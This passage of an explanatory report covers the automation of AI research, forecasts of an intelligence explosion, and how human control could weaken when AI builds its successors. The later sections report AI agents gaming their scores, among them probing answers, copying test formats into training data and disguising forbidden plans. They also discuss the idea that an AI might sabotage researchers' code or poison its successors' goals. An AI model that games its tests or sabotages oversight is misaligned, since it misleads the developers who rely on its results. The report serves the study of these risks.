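The agents' judgement was much worse. They started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original researchers', but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One human reviewer objected that the other agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both agents asked AI reviewers for feedback, and their own built-in reviewer never recommended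 acceptance. They responded mainly by adding caveats, although they needed to rethink the research. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and having spent months answering the same questions in their own way might have made them less open to another approach. But the problems were serious enough that a friendlier grader would probably have rejected the papers too. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to try newer models.

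The result's implications for an intelligence explosion are less clear. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is raising scores on a known measure step by step. If it is mostly step-by-step improvement, poor judgement may not hold AI back for long.

The agents' judgement could also improve quickly. The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts considered most serious, although they mixed them in with minor complaints. If AI can reliably recognise bad research, developers could use its verdicts to train agents to do better research. But both papers were bad, so the test doesn't show whether the AI reviewers were good judges or would have rejected any paper.

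### How much depends on *r*

Forecasters could avoid some of these problems by working from *r*, the returns to research effort. Fully automated research accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues report 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21 for Ho and Whitfill's three estimates. The first two intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

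Chan and colleagues calculate the time to a tenfold pace only for the average estimates, which give an *r* of about 1.39. Other values in their equation give very different answers. The table varies the returns to extra labour and keeps β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 1.01. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, as in their example.

| *r* | Doublings needed for a tenfold pace | Time needed | Total gain in efficiency by then |
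|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 3.7 | 9 months | 13 times |
| 1.39 | 8.5 | 17 months | 370 times |
| 1.20 | 16.4 | 2 years 7 months | 90,000 times |
| 1.07 | 47 | 7 years | 140 trillion times |
| 1.00 or less | – | Never | – |

The difference between 1.39 and 1.07 is much smaller than the width of any of the three intervals, but it changes the time from about a year and a half to seven years. Even seven years is probably too short. The 700-fold gain in training efficiency between 2019 and 2026 amounted to fewer than ten doublings. At an *r* of 1.07, software would need 47 doublings, and it would probably reach a physical or mathematical limit long before then. An *r* slightly above 1 might therefore never lead to what people would call an explosion. At 0.9, the first ten doublings would take about five years, and the pace would fall by half over that time.

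These times also start from full automation, so anyone who wants a calendar date has to forecast that as well.

The estimates of *r* might also be biased, and the most worrying bias comes from compute. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually look at how much AI has improved, work out how much of that more compute would explain, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which this goes wrong. Suppose capability is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the amount of compute, but better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. A company already has better algorithms than it can use, and its compute grows from 10 units to 100. The algorithm quality it can use also rises from 10 to 100, so its capability grows a hundredfold, from 10 × 10 = 100 to 100 × 100 = 10,000. An analyst who expects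 ten times the compute to produce ten times the capability will attribute the other factor of ten to better algorithms, even though there would have been no gain without the extra compute.

If something like this has happened, past data overstate what software could achieve on a fixed number of computers. For example, if the number of researchers doubles and algorithmic efficiency appears to quadruple, *r* seems to be 2. But if one of those two doublings in efficiency was possible only because compute was growing, *r* on a fixed number of computers is 1, and progress wouldn't accelerate. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large amounts of compute because companies kept adding more. If the supply stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement.

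Other errors could push the estimates either way. Counting published authors, as Ho and Whitfill do, can miss people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped. If the number of people they counted doubled while the number who contributed quadrupled, their estimate of *r* would be twice as high as it should be. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, such as better ways for models to use tools, and including these could raise *r*.

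### Figures that AI companies keep private

Companies could reduce much of this uncertainty by publishing data they have or could collect. At present, outsiders learn what companies choose to announce. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, the document in which OpenAI describes its models' abilities and risks, doesn't mention this.

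Chan and colleagues warn that AI could take over much of the research without outsiders noticing, because companies use new research systems internally before they release them. Field and colleagues asked interviewees whether companies would release models that could greatly speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reasons for secrecy were that a release would help competitors and that serving customers would use up compute needed for research. Companies also need revenue and investment, which gives them a reason to release the models. But if they keep their best research systems private, anyone who judges progress by public releases will notice an acceleration late.

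Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they most want companies to publish, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies to track. The lists overlap, but the second also covers how well people are supervising the research.

| Question | Data that Cunningham and colleagues request | Measures that Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are methods improving? | Compute used to train models since 2024 | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given test score |
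| How much of the research does AI do? | Share of technical advances that AI produced; productivity gains from a better model, measured in a randomised trial | Results on AI research tests, including comparisons with people and mixed teams; staff surveys; how researchers spend their time; number of researchers and spread of their performance |
| What does research use? | Spending on staff, experiments and running AI, and how each changes over time | Compute as a share of research spending; how companies divide compute between activities |
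| Can people still supervise it? | – | Use of AI in high-stakes decisions; what AI may do without approval; defects in its work; attempts by AI to subvert research; tests for misaligned behaviour; tests of whether supervisors would catch sabotage |

One of the largest gaps is how much companies spend on running AI for their own research, on which Cunningham and colleagues found no public data. Without it, outsiders can't tell how fast research effort is growing, so they can't work out whether the loop is close to sustaining itself. The productivity gain from each improvement in AI matters just as much, and Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate it from a staff survey.

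A company could test whether a shortage of compute limits research by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice as much of both. If the managers said that more researchers would achieve little without more compute, that would be a reason to doubt an explosion driven by software alone. But their answers would be opinions, and might not hold for a workforce a thousand times larger.

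A single measure could also be misleading. A fall in the number of researchers might mean that AI had replaced them or that the company was short of money. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend looking at several measures together. For instance, if a company were using AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI's work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

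Companies have reason not to publish all of this, since how they divide their compute could reveal their plans to competitors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry totals made public. Chan and colleagues say that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which figures they must report. Confidential reports would help governments prepare, but public forecasters would still have much less information.

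### Forecasts of different events

Published forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors, gave his forecast in May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the views of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from the public, and its figures here are from its July 2026 list of questions. METR ran a pilot study with experts and superforecasters in August 2025.

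| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent | 2027, in a scenario |
| Jack Clark | An AI that could build its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panel members agree that artificial general intelligence exists | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
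| METR pilot study | Effective compute, which combines compute and algorithmic efficiency, grows three times as fast | 20% (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) by 2029 |

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from the forecasts answering different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus's stricter question requires an AI that can, among other things, assemble a model car, which has little to do with AI research. Clark's event, an AI building its own successor, is much closer to the start of an explosion, but it could happen without progress speeding up. The forecasts could all be roughly right. For example, AI might build its own successor in 2028 but not match the best professionals in every field until 2050, because further improvements turned out to be much harder.

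Only METR's pilot study included a direct question about an acceleration. But a surge in chip production might cause that acceleration, and a threefold increase is much smaller than the tenfold one in Chan and colleagues' example.

People inside AI companies seem to expect AI research to be fully automated soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, interprets their letter as implying that the companies are close to fully automating this research. The employees can see evidence that outsiders can't, but OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast, and "close" doesn't specify when full automation will happen.

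### Where AI researchers disagree

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people: current and former staff of leading AI companies, academics, and a few people from other companies and nonprofits. Seventeen described much the same path. AI would first become very good at coding, then take over parts of research while people set the direction, and eventually carry out whole research projects itself.

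They agreed much less about what would happen after that. One researcher at a leading company compared it to an event horizon, much as Vinge had written of a wall across the future. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

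They also disagreed about how hard it would be to automate the research. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues' agents later failed similarly, starting with reasonable ideas but judging them badly.

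Participants offered several explanations for the split between companies and universities. Company researchers said they had seen progress first-hand and had watched earlier arguments against it turn out to be wrong. Sceptics replied that companies tend to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. People who already believe in rapid progress may also be more likely to join these companies. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion could make someone look like a crank. These explanations don't show which side is right. Company researchers have both better information and stronger incentives to be optimistic, and outsiders would need the companies' data to tell how much each affects their views.

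Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 accepted, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the evidence from 2026 was available, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which was too early. More recent forecasts of AI performance on tests have often been too low. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

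Kirgis and colleagues also collected predictions before their experiment from twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. These collaborators knew the set-up and the models of the day, but still misjudged which parts of research AI could already do. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak recommendation to accept, and neither paper did. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, whereas the agents solved nearly all of their technical problems.

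Someone who predicts AI test scores well may still fail to predict an intelligence explosion, because that also requires knowing how much improvements in AI speed up research. METR's question about a threefold acceleration tests this more directly, but the answer may not be known until 2029.

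## What happens to human control when AI designs its successors

AI companies have begun handing their research over to AI without knowing whether an intelligence explosion will follow. Human control could weaken during the handover even if progress never accelerated, because people would understand less of the research and would have to rely on each generation of AI to build the next one safely.

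### How people lose track of the research

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI might take over alignment research. At first, AI agents run experiments and build tests, while people choose what to study and decide what the results mean. Later, the agents also propose new lines of research, invent the measures of success and assemble the evidence that the next AI is safe. People then have about as much influence as a research funder that reads the reports and can refuse to renew a grant, but doesn't see the decisions the researchers made along the way.

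Agents make many such decisions even at the early stage. An agent testing a new model for dangerous behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and what counts as a bad response. A person who reads only the results may never learn that the agent left out an important case.

People also learn to judge research by doing it. An engineer who has spent years fixing failed training runs can often tell from a graph that something is wrong. If AI does all the repairs, new engineers will never learn that skill, and older ones will know only methods that AI has replaced. Chan and colleagues expect some expertise to be lost this way, but they don't measure the loss.

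So far, checking an AI's research seems easier than doing it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on an alignment problem at Anthropic. Understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took the researchers far less time than finding them themselves would have. But they expect AI to produce ideas that are hard to verify if developers reward it only for results.

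### When decisions come faster than review

Even a skilled reviewer needs time. In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares people in charge of a superintelligence to a very slow chief executive. As the newsletter Import AI describes the analogy, the executive runs at one fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, almost 17 days pass for the staff. If the executive takes two weeks to look into a worrying report, nearly two years pass at the company.

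Even loyal staff would have to make thousands of decisions without asking the executive, and many of the executive's instructions would be out of date by the time they arrived. Aguirre concludes that such differences in speed and depth of thought make control either impossible or meaningless.

Developers might keep some control over an AI that works much faster than people by requiring it to stop after each step until a person approves it. But at fifty times human speed, an AI does an hour of human work in 72 seconds. If a person then spends an hour reviewing that work, the AI is idle 98% of the time. A competitor that reviewed only one piece of work in fifty would get about 25 times as much done.

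The speed gap therefore threatens control mainly through competition. The speaker in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, expects that AI-run companies could operate much faster than human-run ones, and thinks the same might be true of armies and governments. Competition would give people in all of these a reason to review less and less of the AI's work.

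### How faults pass from one generation to the next

An AI that helps build its successor might write training examples, mark the successor's answers or design the tests it has to pass. A mistake in any of these tasks could give the successor an unintended fault. Chan and colleagues also warn that a misaligned AI could "poison" the development of its successors, for instance by giving them its own aims.

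Suppose each generation of AI has a 95% chance of keeping the goals that people intended. The chance that ten generations in a row keep them is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A company that was 95% confident at every step would still face about a 40% chance of ending up with an AI that has the wrong goals.

This calculation assumes that the risk is the same each time, that the risks are independent, and that nobody ever repairs a fault. The table shows what happens if these assumptions change.

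| Risk of losing the intended goals | Chance that the tenth generation has them |
|---|---|
| 5% each time, independent and never repaired | 60% |
| 5% at first, rising by one percentage point each generation | 37% |
| 5% at first, halving each generation | 90% |
| 5% each time, but people repair the goals of half of all faulty generations when they build the next | 91% |
| 5% once, because every generation relies on the same method and it either works for all of them or for none | 95% |

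Repair makes the biggest difference over a long period, because it keeps the chance at about 91% however many generations follow, instead of letting it fall towards zero. But somebody has to notice the fault, and the faulty system has to let people correct it. Both become less likely if people understand less of the research while the systems become more capable.

The last row shows that a shared risk can make a long chain safer than it looks, but shared errors also make checks less reliable. If three safety tests each miss a dangerous fault 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they miss it for the same reason, all three will miss it one time in ten, so a company that treated the tests as independent could underestimate the risk of missing the fault a hundredfold. Bowkis and colleagues think AI agents' work may share more errors than human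 work does, because the agents share weights, training methods and data.

### When a successor's score rises but its performance falls

A company might use an automated check to decide whether each new version is better than the last. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that, for some programs, any such check will either approve a change that isn't an improvement or reject one that is. As in the proof about the halting problem, they construct a program that performs badly if the check approves it and well if the check rejects it.

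Adding randomness to the check doesn't help, and neither does requiring it to find just one good candidate instead of judging them all. But this proof, like the one about harm-checkers, allows a cautious check that never approves a bad change while rejecting many good ones.

Moser and colleagues also consider a check that runs each candidate for a limited time, as real tests do. Such a check can reliably find a candidate with a better test score, but they show that a series of approved changes can lower true performance even though each change raises the score. Suppose each new version gains two points on a day-long test but gets five points worse at month-long projects. After ten versions, the test score would be 20 points higher and performance on month-long projects 50 points lower. The result doesn't show how often this would happen.

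### Whether an AI would want a successor

An AI that understood these problems might not want to build a successor. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a more capable AI could threaten the AI that built it for the same reasons that a superintelligence could threaten people.

Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and considers building a better one. If each AI wants to maximise only the paper clips it makes itself, they will compete for metal. The first AI could instead train its successor on the same reward it received. But training may have taught the first AI to value bending metal into paper clips, much as the agent that earned rewards for opening chests came to value keys. The successor might find that casting paper clips is quicker and come to value casting. It would make more paper clips but would fail by the first AI's standards.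 The mistake could be permanent because, as Salib points out, a successor with different goals wouldn't want to change back.

To avoid this, the AI would have to identify its own goals in billions of weights and reproduce them in another network, which is much the same alignment problem that people face.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself and solving alignment. Salib thinks AIs will most likely acquire them in that order. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, only a few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that followed the same order would see the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. He therefore predicts that, if the AIs get to decide, progress will level off for a while at roughly human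 ability, giving people a chance to solve alignment first.

But some improvements carry little of this risk. An AI that ran the same weights more efficiently could run more copies of itself without training a new model, and in many models of AI progress this is enough for research to accelerate. Salib replies that copies might compete with one another if each cared only about its own output. He accepts that running on faster hardware would be relatively safe, though he thinks even that could change an AI's priorities.

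*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues instead that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Both sides rely on instrumental convergence, which doesn't settle whether improving itself or protecting its present goals would matter more to an AI when the two conflict. Competition might settle it, because if some AIs chose not to improve themselves, the ones that did would become the most capable.

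An AI's reluctance to build a successor would also matter only if the AI could act on it. At present, developers decide to build successors, and AI helps because they ask it to. Salib acknowledges that people could waste the pause by pushing AI past human level themselves. He also suggests that AIs might try to prevent this by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. Such sabotage might delay an intelligence explosion, but people would already have lost control of the AIs responsible.

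### Why an AI can't easily prove its successor safe

An AI would have less to fear from a successor if it could prove the successor was safe. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem with such proofs, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses as the "Löbian obstacle".

Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a more capable AI that follows the same rule. It can't check all of the successor's future proofs in advance, so it has to prove that anything the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same logic, the first AI has to prove that its own logic never leads to a false conclusion.

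A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows why this fails. Suppose the AI accepts, for any action, that if it can prove the action safe, the action is safe. Now take a dangerous action and a sentence S, which reads: "If I can prove S, then this action is safe." The AI can reason as follows:

1. If I can prove S, I can also prove that I can prove S.
2. Combining that with S itself, I can prove that the action is safe.
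3. I trust my proofs, so the action is safe.
4. I have now shown that if I can prove S, the action is safe. That is what S says, so I have proved S.
5. Since I have proved S, the action is safe.

An AI with general trust in its own proofs could "prove" any action safe without examining it, so a consistent AI can't have that trust. The simplest solution is for each AI to approve only successors with weaker rules of logic than its own, but this works against self-improvement.

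Logicians have found ways around the problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports two constructions in which each agent in an endless series can justify activating the next, and no agent's logical power falls below a set level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents systems for reasoning about knowledge and belief that avoid the problem.

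The problem may also have little to do with current AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that successful AI now relies on statistical learning instead of logic, and that even proofs about the real world depend on assumed probabilities. A neural network can help build its successor without proving anything. But developers who wanted a guarantee that lasted through every generation would have to solve the problem, or else rely on tests to decide whether to trust each new system.

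### Letting AI do the safety research

AI might make those tests, and the rest of safety research, much better. Two studies from Anthropic's research programmes tried this in 2026.

Wen and colleagues had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve weak-to-strong training. The weak model was an eighth of the strong one's size, and the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The agents started with different research directions and shared their findings and code.

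Two of the human researchers had already spent seven days adjusting four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model's ability and the strong model's full ability. After five more days, the agents had recovered 97%. Their work took 800 hours of agent time in total and cost about $18,000.

The result is impressive, but it overstates how useful the methods were. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see their score each time, so the success of their best methods came partly from luck and from being adjusted to that test. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on other tasks. One worked for both mathematics and coding, while the other failed on coding. When they tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted the idea badly.

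The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. For example, they found the right answer to a question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score went up. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found others.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider range of problems. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten faults in small models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs and obeying instructions hidden in documents. The agents could train a model for about 30 minutes per attempt and see its scores on several tests, but Chen and colleagues kept another test for each fault secret. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method improved the result on the secret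 test. The methods tested on larger models still worked on models up to 4.7 times the original size.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

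Chen and colleagues also had an AI work on a model slightly more capable than itself. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, produced an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. But the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so this is weak evidence about supervising a far more capable system.

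These experiments are good evidence that AI can help correct faults that people already know how to measure. When a fault is new and has no test, an automated researcher has no measure to improve. Other faults may appear only when an AI works for days at a time. Chen and colleagues think this could make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to test. They also didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

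### Who checks the AI's safety research

In Chen and colleagues' study, an AI monitor looked for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it had copied the format of a test into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a method reported in the study. But Claude Opus 4.8 had also done the research, so the count could leave out any cheating that it tends not to recognise.

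Bowkis and colleagues think that automated safety research could go badly wrong even if no AI ever cheated. They point to tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people consistently misjudge. One such task is deciding whether a model that is honest in tests will still be honest once it has real power. Developers train agents to produce work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some may be mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

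The result could be a convincing but false assessment that the next AI is safe, even though nobody tried to deceive anyone. Science often recovers from such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But with a very capable AI, people might discover the mistake only after they had started using a dangerous system.

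Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to get reliable work on tasks that people can't judge well. Developers could use scalable oversight, or train agents on easier tasks and hope the skills carry over. Neither approach is ready yet. For example, many oversight methods break a hard question into parts but include no clear way to combine answers that may share the same error.

People can still make the work easier to check. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results, and had an AI reviewer compare the paper with the code. This kept the agents from inventing an explanation afterwards. Wen and colleagues suggest training AI to make its ideas understandable, which would help for as long as people could follow the explanations.

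### Proposals for keeping people in charge

Other proposals would slow the handover or let more people watch it. Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider several of these, including requiring a company to show that its safety measures are adequate before it continues development. The company could do this with a safety case, which is an organised argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

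| Proposal | Problem it addresses | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on capability gains in a given period | Progress is too fast for people to review | A measure of capability that is hard to manipulate |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Outsiders can't see how companies use AI in research | Access, independence and enough expertise |
| Safety cases before training continues | Companies can go ahead without good evidence of safety | Reviewers who can find the flaws |
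| Internationally verified pacing | A country or company that slows down may fall behind | Ways to detect secret research |

A limit on gains would address the speed gap most directly, and at first it might barely slow development. Suppose a company could double the quality of its software at most once every three months. In Chan and colleagues' example of an accelerating loop, the first two doublings take longer than that anyway, so the limit would cause no delay until the third. The ninth takes half a month, so the company would have to spend five sixths of its time waiting. The limit would apply mainly during an explosion, but that is also when the company would gain most from breaking it. Regulators would also need to agree on how to measure gains, and even METR's time horizon can depend heavily on how METR scores cheating.

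Evaluators inside companies could supply better measurements. Chan and colleagues compare them to the inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at power plants. The evaluators could see unreleased systems and ask why a company had trusted an AI with a decision. But they would have the same trouble keeping up with the AI as the company's own staff, and watching the research wouldn't slow it down unless they could also order a halt.

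A safety case would make the company responsible for showing that it was safe to continue. But AI would probably write more and more of the case, and reviewers might approve a persuasive argument with a serious error in it, which is the weakness Bowkis and colleagues describe.

None of these would restrain a competitor in another country, so Chan and colleagues also recommend research into how to verify international agreements. They suggest closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, with ways to pause particular jobs. Such oversight could be difficult because inspectors would have to distinguish AI research from a data centre's other work. The proposals would probably work best together. For example, evaluators could report how fast each company was progressing, and an agreement could assure each country that the others were following the same limit.

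Chan and colleagues also suggest testing and running some automated research systems on isolated networks. The attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that isolation can fail.

### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI research would delay its benefits. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other technologies forward by years or decades, so some people would die waiting for treatments that faster progress would have produced. They also warn that governments could abuse the power to slow research, for example by holding back every company except a favoured one. If only the most cautious developers slowed down, less cautious ones could take the lead.

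Slowing AI research could make AI less safe. Wen and colleagues say that a shortage of human researchers is holding back alignment research, and a limit on automated research could make that shortage worse. Regulators could exempt safety work, but it is often hard to separate from other work. For example, a better way to train a strong model on a weaker model's answers could make the strong model safer, more capable or both. Salib says that rules aimed at unlikely dangers could delay discoveries that would make AI safer, although he supports careful regulation. The speaker in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* thinks all the proposals for keeping people in control are flawed, including a pause.

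These arguments work better against halting research now than against a limit that would take effect only if progress became much faster. They also apply less to preparing such a limit. Chan and colleagues argue that governments have to prepare in advance because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. Governments could develop ways to verify an agreement without deciding to slow research, though people who distrust governments have reason to worry about how they would use that power.
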